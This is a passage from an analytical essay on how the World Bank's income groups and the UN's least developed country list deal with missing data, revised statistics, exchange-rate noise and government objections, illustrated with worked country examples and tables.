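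A full table also stops governments from moving their countries toward or away from graduation by choosing which figures to withhold. Suppose the CDP averaged only the indicators a country supplied. Angola's HAI in 2024 was 55.2. Without its two weakest indicators, stunting and school completion, the average would have been 70.9, which together with its income would have qualified Angola for graduation. Without its two strongest, maternal mortality and the balance between girls and boys, the average would have been 44.0.

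Modelled estimates weaken this incentive but do not remove it. When a country has few records of its own, the model bases the country's estimate largely on similar countries, so it misjudges those that do unusually well or badly. A government that wants to stay on the list therefore benefits from withholding data if its country is doing better than the model predicts. The models also depend on decades of surveys from many countries, which do not exist for AI compute.

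UN DESA's country profiles give a single value for each indicator, with its source but no margin of error, so a figure from a recent census looks the same as one that a model has extended over several years without data. The committee can allow for this difference when it discusses a country before recommending graduation. The United Nations publishes the data used in each review since 2000, along with yearly estimates for the years between reviews.

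Ethiopia will be a test case in 2027. If the CDP averages income over 2023 to 2025, it will need a dollar figure for 2024, the year for which the World Bank could not classify Ethiopia in time. The Statistics Division will also have to choose an exchange rate. Averaging over three years reduces a 30% error in one year to about 10%, but the parallel market also distorted the rates for 2023.

### Countries the committee could not decide on

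In its early decades the committee had far fewer estimates, and it could not decide on Angola, Kiribati, Liberia, São Tomé and Príncipe, and Tuvalu because it lacked data. All except Liberia had become independent in the 1970s and had had little time to build up statistics. All five joined the list later: São Tomé and Príncipe in 1982, Kiribati and Tuvalu in 1986, Liberia in 1990 and Angola in 1994.

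Angola waited longest. UN DESA cites committee reports on its inclusion from 1977, 1978 and 1994, the last of which led to its entry. Missing data may not explain all of the 16 years between the last two reports, because Angola's circumstances also changed. But if it already qualified in 1978, it went without the benefits of LDC status for all that time because nobody could prove that it was poor enough.

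A country that the committee declines to classify keeps its current status. A country outside the list therefore misses out on the benefits of being listed, which gives its government a strong reason to produce the missing figures. One already on the list keeps its trade preferences until the committee decides. If the CDP still declined to judge countries with missing data, a government that feared graduation could delay it by ceasing to publish.

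## Handling figures that change after publication

Statisticians revise figures for past years when they have a new census or better surveys, so a country can change income groups even though its economy has not changed. Between July 2023 and July 2026, the World Bank moved countries between income groups 26 times. The Bank attributed seven of those moves mainly to revisions, including two of the three downward moves.

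Neither the Bank nor the CDP reopens a finished round when figures change after publication. Each waits for the next round, which is at most a year away at the Bank and three years away at the CDP.

### Where revisions come from

Statisticians revise both parts of income per person, national income and population.

The Bank's demographers rely heavily on the UN's *World Population Prospects*, which comes out every two years. Between censuses, demographers update the last count using assumptions about births, deaths and migration, so a new census can change the total sharply. Census results take years to affect the income groups. American Samoa's 2020 census led the UN to cut its population estimate by 18.3%, and the World Bank (2023) gives this as the main reason the territory entered the high-income group in July 2023. Togo's 2022 census affected its group only in July 2026.

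National accounts change for more reasons. Fantom and Serajuddin (2016), in *The World Bank's Classification of Countries by Income*, a paper by two members of the Bank's staff, list several weaknesses that a statistics office may later correct:

- The economy may have changed quickly while the framework of the accounts stayed the same.
- Poor countries can measure informal and subsistence work only roughly, and such work probably makes up a larger share of their income.
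- The register of businesses may be incomplete, so that surveys miss formal firms as well.
- Many low- and middle-income countries follow old versions of the international standard for national accounts. The current version at the time dated from 2008, and some countries were still using the one from 1953.

When an office corrects several of these at once, estimated GDP jumps. In 2010, Ghana raised its estimate of 2006 GDP by around 60%, partly through rebasing. Nigeria published rebased accounts in 2014 that put its 2012 GDP above South Africa's. Algeria brought its accounts into line with current standards, for example by counting research and development as investment and covering more unrecorded activity, which raised its estimated GDP for 2018 to 2022 by 13.3% on average. The World Bank (2024) names this revision as the main reason Algeria moved to upper-middle income in July 2024, with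 growth of 4.1% contributing less.

Revisions most routinely happen when final accounts replace early ones. For most borrowing countries, the Bank's country economists supply national accounts around March for the year that ended in December, and statistics offices may keep working on that year's figures long afterwards. A small correction of this kind matters only if the country is close to a threshold, as Viet Nam was in 2025.

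The table lists the revisions whose size is given in the Bank's publications. For Ghana and China, the year is when the country revised its accounts; for the others, it is when the Bank's income groups first reflected the change. The last column shows how much the revision alone would change income per person.

| Country and year | What changed | Size of revision | Effect on income per person |
|---|---|---|---|
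| China, 2006 | GDP | +17% | +17% |
| Ghana, 2010 | GDP | about +60% | about +60% |
| Algeria, 2024 | GDP | +13.3% | +13.3% |
| Jordan, 2026 | GDP | almost +10% | almost +10% |
| American Samoa, 2023 | population | −18.3% | +22.4% |
| Jordan, 2023 | population | +8.6% | −7.9% |
| Cabo Verde, 2025 | population | −12.8% | +14.7% |
| Namibia, 2025 | population | +13.8% | −12.1% |
| Togo, 2026 | population | −11.7% | +13.3% |

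All the revisions to national accounts were upward, as was Nigeria's. This may be because most of the faults Fantom and Serajuddin list in poor countries' accounts omit some output, so correcting them adds to the total. Revisions to population estimates went both up and down.

These sizes are a poor guide to the usual revision, because the Bank explains its figures in detail only for countries that change groups. A large revision is much more likely than a small one to move a country into another group. The Bank's notes do not cover the hundreds of smaller corrections that leave a country in the same group.

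Because revisions tend to raise income figures, a country with weak statistics may look poorer than it is for many years. Ghana may be an example. The CDP kept Ghana off the UN list in 2000 because it thought the poor scores were temporary. If some of the output that statisticians found in 2010 already existed in 2000, the income figure that helped Ghana meet the criteria for listing was too low, and the CDP's decision was right, though the CDP could not have known about the missing output.

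### The Bank's fixed year

The World Bank keeps the income groups fixed from one July to the next, even if data are revised, to give users consistency (Fantom and Serajuddin). It also fixes the income thresholds between groups for 12 months, regardless of later revisions (World Bank, 2019). The Bank calculates each year's thresholds from the previous year's rounded ones, so a later correction to an old inflation figure probably never affects them.

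On the following 1 July, the Bank uses the revised figure in full, without phasing in a large change or asking whether the country's economy has changed.

The World Bank also leaves past income groups unchanged. Its 2025 note lists Cabo Verde's new income beside the old figure of $4,280 "as of July 1st, 2024" and gives the country's old group as lower-middle income. By then the Bank knew that the population estimate behind the old figure was too high.

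The World Bank's group averages change retroactively because its World Development Indicators database applies the current groups to every past year. When Namibia moved in 2025, its data for earlier decades shifted from the upper-middle average to the lower-middle one. Fantom and Serajuddin admit that this occasionally confuses users, but they are not sure that a workable alternative exists. The low-income group's past averages can also be misleading, because they now exclude the countries that grew fastest and cover only those that stayed poor or became poor later.

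The Bank is more flexible with its lending categories and can reassign a country between them at any time, according to its help page.

### Fresh scores and settled decisions at the CDP

The CDP calculates every score afresh at each review, so it picks up revisions without needing a special rule for them.

The reviews are three years apart and each averages three years of income, so a year's income normally counts in only one review. If a country now corrected its income for 2021, which the 2024 review used, its next score would change only if the correction also changed the figures for later years. Rebasing usually does this, because it changes the level of the whole series. The vulnerability index covers longer periods, measuring export instability over 20 years and disaster victims over 15, so a correction to an old export figure can affect several more reviews.

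Small revisions can change whether a country meets the income criterion. In the 2024 review, Benin's income per person was $1,316 and the graduation threshold was $1,306, so a population estimate 1% higher would have put Benin below the threshold. Nepal, at $1,300, would have crossed it if its population estimate had been 0.5% lower. Neither change would have altered the overall result, since Nepal already met two criteria and Benin met only one.

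The CDP also has a principle of consistency over time. According to UN DESA, refinements to the criteria, and to how the CDP applies them, should not call into question recent decisions on joining or leaving the list. The principle concerns the CDP's own changes of method, such as its switch from school enrolment to school completion, and does not mention revised data.

The graduation procedure protects earlier findings from revised data in much the same way. UN DESA's account of the two-review rule doesn't include recalculating the first review with later figures. Suppose a country passed in 2021 and again in 2024, and a new census then showed that it had been too poor to pass in 2021. It would still have met the criteria twice, but the CDP could consider the census before making its recommendation.

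The CDP has ways to find errors before it decides. Its secretariat shares preliminary data with the government ahead of the second review so they can settle discrepancies. UNCTAD compares the CDP's indicators with national statistics in its study of the country's vulnerability. Once the General Assembly has set a graduation date, a correction can help mainly by persuading the Assembly to allow more time. A country that has already graduated would have to qualify again to re-enter the category.

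### Whether four countries would have moved anyway

Cabo Verde, Namibia, Togo and Jordan all changed income groups in 2025 or 2026 after large revisions to their data. Simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the revisions' effect. Multiplying GNI per capita by the new population and dividing by the old one undoes a population revision. Cabo Verde's population was 12.8% smaller after the revision, so its $5,000 becomes 5,000 × 0.872, or about $4,360. Dividing GNI per capita by the ratio of new GDP to old GDP undoes a GDP revision. Jordan's GDP was 10% larger after the revision, so its $5,260 becomes 5,260 / 1.10, or about $4,780.

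The table also shows the reverse calculation, which applies the revision to the previous year's figure and leaves out a year of growth. The incomes before and after each move come from the World Bank's notes for 2025 and, for Togo and Jordan, its note for 2026. The line is the upper income limit of the lower of the two groups.

| Country and round | Previous figure | New figure | Line | New figure without the revision | Previous figure with the revision |
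|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cabo Verde, 2025 | $4,280 | $5,000 | $4,495 | $4,360 | $4,910 |
| Namibia, 2025 | $4,870 | $4,240 | $4,495 | $4,830 | $4,280 |
| Togo, 2026 | $1,010 | $1,350 | $1,175 | $1,190 | $1,140 |
| Jordan, 2026 | $4,430 | $5,260 | $4,635 | $4,780 | $4,870 |

By this arithmetic, without the revision Cabo Verde would have stayed in the lower-middle group and Namibia in the upper-middle group. Togo and Jordan would still have moved up, with Togo clearing its threshold by about $15 and Jordan by about $145.

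The Bank agrees on the first two. It attributes the 16.8% rise in Cabo Verde's income per person to the smaller population figure, and Namibia's 12.9% fall to the larger one, even though Namibia's economy grew by 3.7% in 2024. Namibia would have stayed in the upper-middle group if its population had been revised upward by no more than about 7%, but the revision was 13.8%.

The World Bank's explanation for Togo conflicts with the arithmetic. The Bank calls the population revision "the deciding factor", although Togo's economy grew by 5.9% in 2025 and exchange rates played a role. It also says Jordan changed groups because its national accounts were revised, with growth of 2.8% contributing.

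Neither revision looks decisive from the division alone. Togo's income per person rose by 34%. The smaller population accounts for a 13% rise, and growth, prices and exchange rates would have to account for a further 18%. Without a year of growth, the revision would have left Togo at $1,140, still below the line (last column).

But dividing is only approximate, and Togo's margin is thin. There are several reasons for caution:

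- The percentage may describe a different year. The population changes for Cabo Verde and Namibia are for 2023, while the incomes are for 2024. Jordan's 10% is for 2023 and its income is for 2025. The Bank does not give a year for Togo's 11.7%. If the cut for 2025 was just over 13%, Togo would have been below the line without it.
- GDP is not GNI. Jordan revised its GDP, and its income from abroad may not have changed in proportion.
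- The Atlas exchange rate depends on the country's own inflation, as measured by its national accounts. Rebasing can change that measure and so change the exchange rate too.
- The Bank rounds incomes to the nearest $10. This is a minor point, since rounding alone could not bring Togo below the line.

Samoa, which moved up in the same round as Cabo Verde, gives an idea of how large such errors can be. Its total income rose by 14.8%, its population grew by 0.6% and its exchange rate was stable, so its income per person should have risen from $4,020 to about $4,590. The Bank published $4,650, which is 1.4% higher. Without the revision, Togo's whole margin above the line is also about 1.4%.

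Another test is how much a country's income per person in dollars would have had to grow to cross the line on the old statistics. Togo would have needed almost 17%. Its real growth was 5.9%, before allowing for population growth, so prices and exchange rates would have had to supply more than ten percentage points. Jordan would have needed nearly 5%, and had real growth of 2.8%. The division implies that Jordan's income per person rose by about 8% even without the revision, which seems high given that growth rate, so the revision probably raised its income per person by more than the 10% that the Bank gives for GDP.

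This test supports the Bank's account of Togo and Jordan but makes its account of Cabo Verde less certain. Cabo Verde needed growth of about 5% to cross the line, and its economy grew by 7.3% in real terms while prices rose by 1.7%, so it could have crossed with its old population. The division gives the opposite result because the $5,000 already includes the effect of exchange rates, and the dollar was strong enough in 2024 to lower the Bank's lines. Growth in local currency can differ widely from growth in the Atlas figure. In Guyana in 2022, total income rose by 86.2% in local currency, but income per person rose by only 60.0% in Atlas dollars.

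Namibia is therefore the clearest case, because it would almost certainly not have moved without the revision. Cabo Verde probably would not have either. Togo and Jordan are too close to call from the published percentages. The Bank has the full series, so its judgment on those two is more likely to be right than a calculation from the percentages.

### Jordan's two moves

Jordan lost its upper-middle-income status in July 2023, the only country to move down that year. The Bank attributed this mainly to an 8.6% rise in the UN's estimate of Jordan's population, based on a new census. Three years later, the larger GDP figure moved it back up. The Jordan Times' *Jordan reclassified as upper-middle-income economy by World Bank* (2026) reported that the new accounts included economic activities missing from earlier official data.

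The two revisions almost cancel out. An 8.6% larger population lowers income per person by 7.9%, and a 10% larger economy then raises it to about 1% above its original level. If both revisions had arrived together, Jordan would probably have stayed in the upper-middle group throughout. Instead, it spent three years in the lower-middle group because its statisticians revised the population figure before the output figure.

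No rule about when to apply revisions could have prevented this, because the Bank used each correction at the first opportunity. Requiring a country to stay above or below a line for several years might have delayed the first move, but three years would barely have been long enough.

### When to apply a correction

A classifying body can apply a correction from the next round only, as soon as it arrives, or retroactively.

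Waiting for the next round makes the groups predictable, so a lender or customs office can look up a country once a year and rely on the answer. But a label everyone knows to be wrong can remain in force until the next round. At the Bank that wait is less than a year, which is short compared with the time it takes to discover errors. Togo's census results took more than three years to affect its income group, so a few more months make little difference.

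The CDP's three-year interval is harder to defend for a country that should be on the list and isn't. If new figures showed in April 2024 that a country was poor enough to join, it would have to wait until the 2027 review. Between 1975 and 1991, the committee held no regular reviews and assessed a country when a request came through ECOSOC or the General Assembly. It could act at any time, but it could overlook a country that had no one to make the request.

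Correcting labels at once keeps them in line with the best available data. This suits decisions that also consider other evidence, like the Bank's lending categories. With a strict formula, it would move countries near a line back and forth. Sri Lanka was $35 above its line in July 2026, so a downward revision of 0.8% in August would have returned it to the lower-middle group. A further revision in October could have moved it up again. Governments could also influence their group by choosing when to publish, even if they reported every figure honestly.

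Outside users would also struggle to keep up. The pharmacy accreditor whose July 2026 table still used the Bank's 2025 groups was one annual update behind. If corrections came all year round, users would often have different lists.

Fantom and Serajuddin show that the Bank tries to avoid this problem when it chooses its data. They think purchasing power rates are better in principle than market exchange rates for comparing incomes. But researchers collect the prices behind purchasing power rates only in certain years and estimate the rates for the years between. Every new round of prices up to then had led to substantial revisions, and Fantom and Serajuddin expected that many countries would have changed groups as a result. They recommended keeping market rates until consistent annual figures existed. The Bank thus accepts a less suitable measure partly because it changes less after publication.

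Retroactive correction gives the most accurate history. By the arithmetic in the last column of the table, all four countries would have changed groups a year earlier, so the groups the Bank published the year before each move were probably wrong. Cabo Verde's corrected income for 2023 was about $4,910, above that year's line of $4,515, and Namibia's was about $4,280, below it. For 2024, Jordan's was about $4,870, well above the line of $4,495, and Togo's was about $1,140, just above the line of $1,135.

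The Bank could publish a corrected list of past groups beside the original, which would help researchers and harm nobody. Applying corrections retroactively is harder when money depends on the group. Cabo Verde would have received any concessions for lower-middle-income countries in a year when it did not qualify, and Namibia would have missed them in a year when it did. Someone would have to decide whether importers owed back duties or lenders owed refunds. Corrections could also cut short the waiting periods that donors and trading partners use. A country stops being eligible for official aid after three high-income years, and a retroactive correction could complete those years in a single day, leaving the country no time to prepare.

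Retroactive correction would also discourage better statistics. Jordan's and Algeria's own statistics offices found the missing output that moved their countries up. If such findings could require countries to repay past benefits, finance ministries would have good reason to delay the next rebasing. It is also unclear how far back a correction should go. Algeria revised five years of accounts, while Ghana's 60% revision applied to a year four years earlier, and some of the added output must have gone uncounted before then.

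Waiting for the next round is the best general rule of the three, provided that rounds are frequent enough for the quantity being measured, which is harder to achieve for AI capability than for income. Its main weakness is that it delays all corrections equally. A year's delay does more harm to a country that lost support because its income was overestimated than to one that keeps support a little too long. The UN already allows for this difference, since a country joins the list immediately but leaves only after years of preparation. A body could do the same with revisions by immediately making those that entitle a country to more support and leaving the rest until the next round. It would still need to set a minimum size for immediate corrections, so that countries closest to a line did not change groups with every new estimate.

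## Keeping noise from moving countries back and forth

A country close to an income threshold can cross it when its currency weakens for a year, then cross back when the currency recovers. Each move may change a tariff or a loan rate although nothing lasting has happened in the economy. The World Bank guards against this by smoothing exchange rates, then compares one year's income with one threshold. The CDP starts from income smoothed in the same way and adds four safeguards: a three-year average, separate thresholds for entry and exit, a test on several criteria, and a second review. All of them also delay justified moves.

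### The Atlas conversion factor

To convert a country's income into dollars, the Bank divides it by the Atlas conversion factor. This is an average of three years' exchange rates, in local currency per dollar, after an adjustment to the two older rates:

Atlas factor = [ e(t) + e(t−1) × r(t−1) + e(t−2) × r(t−2) ] ÷ 3

Here t is the year the Bank is classifying, and e is a year's average market exchange rate. The ratio r(t−1) is the rise in the country's prices since year t−1 divided by the rise in international prices over the same period, and r(t−2) is the same ratio measured from year t−2. The Bank measures the country's prices with the GDP deflator, a price index for everything the economy produces, and international prices with the SDR deflator.

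In the World Bank's example, the exchange rate goes from 3 to 4 to 5 over three years, while local prices rise by 50% and international prices by 10%. The adjustment raises the two older rates to 4.09 and 4.58, so the average of the three is 4.56. Income per person is then $2,194, compared with $2,000 at the latest rate and $2,500 with a plain three-year average.

The adjustment matters because a currency usually loses value when prices at home rise faster than prices abroad. Suppose a country's income per person is 80,000 in local currency and a dollar costs 10, so income is $8,000. Then all local prices double within a year, the currency halves in value, and income doubles to 160,000, leaving real income unchanged. A plain average of the three years' exchange rates (10, 10 and 20) is 13.3, which would put income at $12,000. The Atlas method first doubles the two older rates to account for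 inflation, so the average is 20 and income stays at $8,000.

Smoothing has an effect when the currency falls and prices do not follow. The table starts from the same $8,000 and assumes no inflation anywhere. In one case the exchange rate goes from 10 to 20 and stays there, and in the other it returns to 10 after a year.

| Year | Rate stays at 20: income at market rate | Atlas income | Rate recovers: income at market rate | Atlas income |
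|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fall | $8,000 | $8,000 | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| 1 | $4,000 | $6,000 | $4,000 | $6,000 |
| 2 | $4,000 | $4,800 | $8,000 | $6,000 |
| 3 | $4,000 | $4,000 | $8,000 | $6,000 |
| 4 | $4,000 | $4,000 | $8,000 | $8,000 |

The upper-middle group starts just above $4,635. Converting at market rates would move this country down a group in year 1 in both cases, and back up a year later if the currency recovered. Under the Atlas method, a temporary fall in the currency does not move the country. If the fall is permanent, the country moves down in year 3, two years late.

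The Atlas method can keep a country closer to the line below it for longer. If income had started at $6,000, a one-year fall in the currency would have taken the Atlas figure to $4,500, below the line, and kept it there for three years. At market rates, the country would have been below the line for only one year. Averaging makes a shock smaller but longer, so it helps only if the smaller drop leaves income above the line.

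A longer average would be steadier but slower to reflect real change. According to Fantom and Serajuddin, the Bank averaged over seven years at some point before 1983, then settled on three as the best compromise between smoothing and sensitivity to change. With a seven-year average, the country in the table would move down in year 6 of a permanent fall.

The Bank can also replace an exchange rate that it considers unrepresentative, for example when the rate has moved more than 30% out of line with relative inflation over three years. It typically takes the rate from a normal period and extends it forward using relative inflation. In the table, that would mean keeping the rate at 10 and ignoring the fall. The Bank decides case by case and does this for only a few countries.

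A large currency fall can still move a country to another group. A rebound in the copper price helped Zambia's GDP in 2021, but its currency had weakened so sharply that the World Bank moved the country down to the low-income group in July 2022. By July 2025 the Bank listed Zambia as a lower-middle-income country again.

### What the CDP adds

The CDP averages three years of income, and each year's figure already uses three years of exchange rates. The 2020–2022 average therefore depends on rates from 2018 to 2022, with 2020 counting most and 2018 and 2022 least. In the example above, a currency that halved in the last of the three years would lower the CDP's figure by 8%, from $8,000 to $7,333, while the Atlas figure for that year would fall by 25%. However, the average lags behind growing incomes by about one year's growth. If income rises by 10% a year, the average is about 9% below the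 latest figure.

Averaging can't remove a real shock that lasts. Angola's three-year average fell by 37% between the 2021 and 2024 reviews.

The exit line is 20% above the entry line for income, 10% above it for the HAI and about 10% below it for the EVI. According to UN DESA, the stricter rules for leaving are meant to stop short-term fluctuations from moving countries on and off the list.

The gap keeps a country that has just left from qualifying to return after a small setback. Its income would have to fall by about 17% relative to the lines, which at the 2024 review meant from $1,306 to $1,088. But the gap also delays a growing country's exit. If its income grows 4% a year faster than the lines, it takes between four and five years to cross the gap.

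The gap can also keep a country off the list after its income falls. If Zambia had been able to leave after passing in 2021, it could not have come back in 2024, because its income had fallen a lot but was still $25 too high for entry. A wider gap makes it more important to decide correctly whether a country should leave.

**Several criteria.** To leave the least developed country list, a country has to pass two of the three criteria at thresholds stricter than those for entry, so a single wrong or lucky figure is not enough for a country that meets no other graduation threshold. If the exit rule mirrored the entry rule, a country could leave as soon as it failed one of the three entry criteria.

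The rule for entry has the opposite weakness, since one wrong figure can keep a poor country out. Suppose a country truly qualifies, but each of its three figures has a 10% chance of being on the wrong side of the line. If the errors are independent, the country passes all three tests only 73% of the time. The CDP's rules therefore tend to keep countries where they are, whether on the list or off it.

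A country can graduate on income alone if its income reaches three times the ordinary graduation threshold. The CDP reasons that such a country can pay to deal with its own handicaps. The high multiple also makes up for not requiring a second criterion.

**Two consecutive reviews.** If a country passes once and then fails, the count starts again, and its next pass is treated as its first.

The two-review rule and the normal three years of preparation mean that at least six years pass between a country's first passing and its leaving. A country that fails the second review has to start again, which can delay its exit by six years. If Zambia had passed again in 2024, it could have left in 2027. Because it failed, it would have to pass in 2027 and 2030, and could leave in 2033.

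The two reviews use separate income data, because the years in their averages do not overlap. But the 2024 review measured export instability, which is part of the EVI, over 2003 to 2022. If the 2021 review used the same pattern, its window was 2000 to 2019, and the two windows shared 17 of their 20 years. A country that passed on this indicator in 2021 was therefore likely to pass again in 2024, whatever had happened to its exports since.

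The CDP's safeguards seem to keep countries from moving on and off the list. Seven countries had graduated by the end of 2023, and none had rejoined by April 2024. No country outside the list had met the entry criteria since the 2021 review either. But seven is a small number, and rejoining is so difficult that the lack of returns is weak evidence that every exit was justified.

### One line and one year at the Bank

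Beyond the Atlas adjustment, the Bank does nothing to prevent reversals. Fantom and Serajuddin note that a country gets no "settling" period after it crosses a line.

They used the Bank's historical classifications for fiscal years 2002 to 2016 to list 12 countries that had returned to an earlier group within three years. The table gives each country's sequence of groups, with the years spent in each intermediate group in brackets (L is low income, LM lower-middle, UM upper-middle and H high). The third column counts a reversal whenever a country returned within three years to the group it had just left. The last column applies a hypothetical rule to the same data, under which a country changes group only after three consecutive years on the other side of a threshold.

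| Country | Groups, fiscal years 2002–2016 | Reversals | Reversals under a three-year rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albania | LM, UM (2), LM (1), UM | 2 | 0 |
| Antigua and Barbuda | UM, H (1), UM (2), H (4), UM (3), H | 3 | 1 |
| Barbados | H, UM (1), H (1), UM (3), H | 3 | 1 |
| Equatorial Guinea | LM, L (3), UM (3), H | 0 | 0 |
| Fiji | LM, UM (3), LM (2), UM | 2 | 0 |
| Hungary | UM, H (5), UM (2), H | 1 | 0 |
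| Latvia | LM, UM (8), H (1), UM (2), H | 2 | 0 |
| Malta | H, UM (1), H | 1 | 0 |
| Mauritania | L, LM (1), L (1), LM | 2 | 0 |
| Solomon Islands | L, LM (1), L (1), LM | 2 | 0 |
| South Sudan | LM, L (1), LM (1), L | 2 | 0 |
| Türkiye | UM, LM (3), UM | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | | **21** | **3** |

Equatorial Guinea scores zero because it never returned to a group it had held earlier in these years. Its place on the list presumably reflects its group before 2002.

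Twenty-one reversals in 14 annual updates is a modest number for more than 200 economies. Fantom and Serajuddin think some are unavoidable, particularly when they reflect political change, economic shocks or conflict. A three-year rule would have removed 18 of the 21, but it would also have delayed every lasting move by two years. Hungary, for example, would have become a high-income country in fiscal year 2011 instead of 2009.

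The rule would not have helped in Türkiye's case. Its income was below the line in fiscal years 2003 to 2005 and above it from 2006. Under the rule, Türkiye would have been in the lower-middle group from 2005 to 2007, so its label would have been too high in 2003 and 2004 and too low in 2006 and 2007.

Countries have continued to move back and forth since then. The Indian news site Scroll.in reported that Sri Lanka rose to the upper-middle group in July 2019, after two decades as a lower-middle-income country. It stayed there for at most two years and was lower-middle again by January 2022, when the International Glaciological Society (2022) posted a copy of the Bank's list. It returned to the upper-middle group in July 2026, less than 1% above the line, so another fall would not be very surprising.

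Palau had been in the high-income group since July 2017, but it fell to upper-middle in July 2022 and returned to high-income in July 2024. A three-year rule would have kept Palau in the high-income group throughout, and Sri Lanka in the lower-middle group until at least 2028.

Fantom and Serajuddin considered two kinds of buffer for the Bank's income groups. A country would move only after three years above a line, or only once it was above the line by a set percentage, and the two could be combined. They thought that, besides adding stability, buffers would give governments and lenders early warning of a likely change. They left the choice open, but found no compelling reason to lengthen the Atlas average.

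Adjusting the lines can also move countries back and forth. Fantom and Serajuddin tested 12 ways of adjusting them for inflation, and in some cases more than ten countries changed group in a single year. They preferred US inflation, partly because it had been relatively stable over the period they examined, but the Bank still uses the SDR deflator.

### Buffers added by users

Several organisations that use the Bank's figures wait before they act on them. The Bank's surcharge on IBRD loans, the OECD's list of aid recipients and the European Union's tariff preferences all have waiting periods of several years. The Bank's lending guidelines have a three-year settling period. Gavi, the alliance that funds vaccines for poorer countries, applies its own threshold to a three-year average of the Bank's income figures.

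This arrangement keeps the Bank's list simple and up to date, and lets each user choose a delay that suits what is at stake. A researcher who wants to know which countries are poor this year needs no delay, while an exporter about to lose a tariff preference needs years.

A user of the World Bank's income groups who adds no buffer takes on all the noise, and may not know that the Bank has left it in. Under rules that require consecutive years, one bad year resets the count. Palau had five consecutive years in the high-income group before July 2022. Its next run began in July 2024 and reached two full years only in July 2026. A country that was above the line in two years out of every three would never complete a run of three.

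### How much each safeguard helps

A simple model helps compare the safeguards. Suppose the line is 100 and a country's true income is 95. The published figure differs from the true one by a random, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 8. The country wrongly crosses the line whenever the error is more than 5.

If the true value is 95, the line is 100 and errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 8, a single reading wrongly crosses the line when the error exceeds 5, or 0.625 standard deviations. This happens about 27% of the time. Two independent readings are both wrong about 7% of the time (0.27 × 0.27). If the line is 20% higher, at 120, the error has to exceed 25, or 3.1 standard deviations, which happens about 0.1% of the time. With the line at 100, averaging three years with independent errors divides the standard deviation by the square root of three,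 to 4.6, and lowers the chance of a wrong crossing to about 14%.

These figures assume that the errors are independent. An error may instead be the same every time, for example because the statistics office uses an outdated base year or population estimate. The last column of the table shows the figures for that case.

| Test | Chance of a wrong crossing, independent errors | Same error every time |
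|---|---|---|
| One reading | 27% | 27% |
| Average of three years | 14% | 27% |
| Two readings in a row | 7% | 27% |
| One reading, line 20% higher | 0.1% | 0.1% |

When readings share the same error, a second reading adds no information, and averaging three readings leaves the error unchanged. In real cases, errors are usually only partly shared. If half of the variance of the errors is shared, two readings in a row are both wrong about 13% of the time.

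Namibia resembles the country in the model. Its 2023 income was about 5% below the line using the later population estimate, but 8% above it using the estimate the Bank had at the time. The population figures for neighbouring years were presumably too low as well, so a second reading a year earlier or later would probably have contained the same error. Namibia would not have crossed a line 20% higher, at about $5,420.

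The gap is therefore the only one of these safeguards that works equally well against both kinds of error, as long as it is wider than the error. Ghana's accounts were off by around 60%, which is more than any reasonable gap would cover.

The gap also holds back countries that deserve to move. A country whose true income is 5% above the ordinary line would pass a single reading 73% of the time, but would pass the higher line only 3% of the time. Requiring consecutive readings is less strict but still slow. If errors are independent, the same country would pass two readings in a row 54% of the time and three in a row 40% of the time. It would take almost six years, on average, to get three passes in a row.

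Requiring a country to meet two criteria gives some protection against errors that persist from one review to the next, which requiring two reviews does not. Income comes from the national accounts, while literacy and stunting come from largely unrelated surveys and censuses. If a country truly meets neither of two criteria and each figure has an independent 27% chance of being wrong, both are wrong about 7% of the time, even if each error lasts for decades. The protection is weaker for a country that already meets one criterion, since it needs only one more error. It is also weaker if both criteria depend on the same population estimate, which affects both income per person and the share of people who are victims of disasters.

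## Who checks, contests and overrides the result

Buffers and averages cannot fix a figure that somebody has falsified or that is out of date, so both systems rely on people to check the figures. The UN also lets governments and its own political bodies object to the result. In October 2026, their objections kept Bangladesh and Nepal on the LDC list for another three years.

### From the statistics office to the decision

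The Bank and the UN both begin with the national accounts that a country's own statistics office compiles, and then work on them separately.

The World Bank's economist for the country clears the estimate before 1 July, and the government has no formal say in the resulting income group.

The UN Statistics Division works from its own database, so a correction that a Bank economist makes in May might not reach the CDP. Before a country's second review, the CDP's secretariat sends the government the preliminary data so that the two can settle discrepancies.

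Two income series are useful because a large gap between them is a warning. The UN Committee for Development Policy's *Report on the twenty-sixth session* (2024) gives disagreement among international sources about Myanmar's income as one reason for not recommending the country for graduation. But if a statistics office publishes false accounts and the World Bank and the UN both use them, the two series will agree.

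Governments can also put their case directly. The CDP made these hearings more formal in the UN Committee for Development Policy's *Reviewing the framework for graduation from the least developed country category* (2025). The procedure for the 2027 review and later ones is:

1. One year after a country first meets the graduation criteria, the CDP appoints one of its members as rapporteur for that country. The rapporteur holds meetings with the government and the senior UN official there.
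2. UNCTAD identifies the country's main vulnerabilities, and UN DESA identifies the main effects of losing LDC status.
3. The secretariat puts these findings into one report, together with the scores and the supplementary indicators.
4. The government submits a written statement and gives a presentation at the preparatory meeting. It can revise the statement until the review itself.

The hearings should matter most in close cases. Rwanda, Uganda and Tanzania met the criteria for the first time in 2024, and the CDP will consider them again in 2027. All three fall short on income, so each has to pass on both HAI and EVI. Uganda's HAI was 66.3, and the minimum is 66. Because the HAI averages six indicators, a two-point drop in any one score would take Uganda below the minimum, so a dispute over a single literacy survey could decide whether it graduates.

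### Who can object, and with what effect

A government can refuse to join the LDC list, as Zimbabwe, Ghana and Papua New Guinea have done, but it cannot refuse to leave. (Ghana's refusal is separate from the CDP's decision in 2000 to treat its poor scores as temporary.) This difference makes sense because other countries pay for the benefits by forgoing tariffs and lending cheaply. A refusal to join costs them nothing, but a veto over leaving would let a country keep the benefits indefinitely.

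Later in the process, several bodies can delay a departure:

| Who | What they can do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Government of a country that meets the entry criteria | keep the country off the list | Zimbabwe, Ghana, Papua New Guinea |
| Government of a country that meets the exit criteria | dispute the data and state its doubts | the Comoros, 2024 |
| CDP | put off its recommendation to the next review | Myanmar, 2021 and 2024 |
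| ECOSOC | leave a recommendation undecided | Tuvalu since 2012, Kiribati since 2018 |
| General Assembly | move the graduation date | Solomon Islands, 2023; Bangladesh and Nepal, 2026 |

The CDP uses its discretion fairly often. In 2024 it considered recommending five countries for graduation after they had met the criteria at consecutive reviews. It recommended Cambodia, Djibouti and Senegal and deferred Myanmar and the Comoros. Myanmar had met all three criteria, but the CDP found that the data did not reflect the severe damage since the military takeover of 2021. The Comoros' own government doubted that it could sustain the country's progress.

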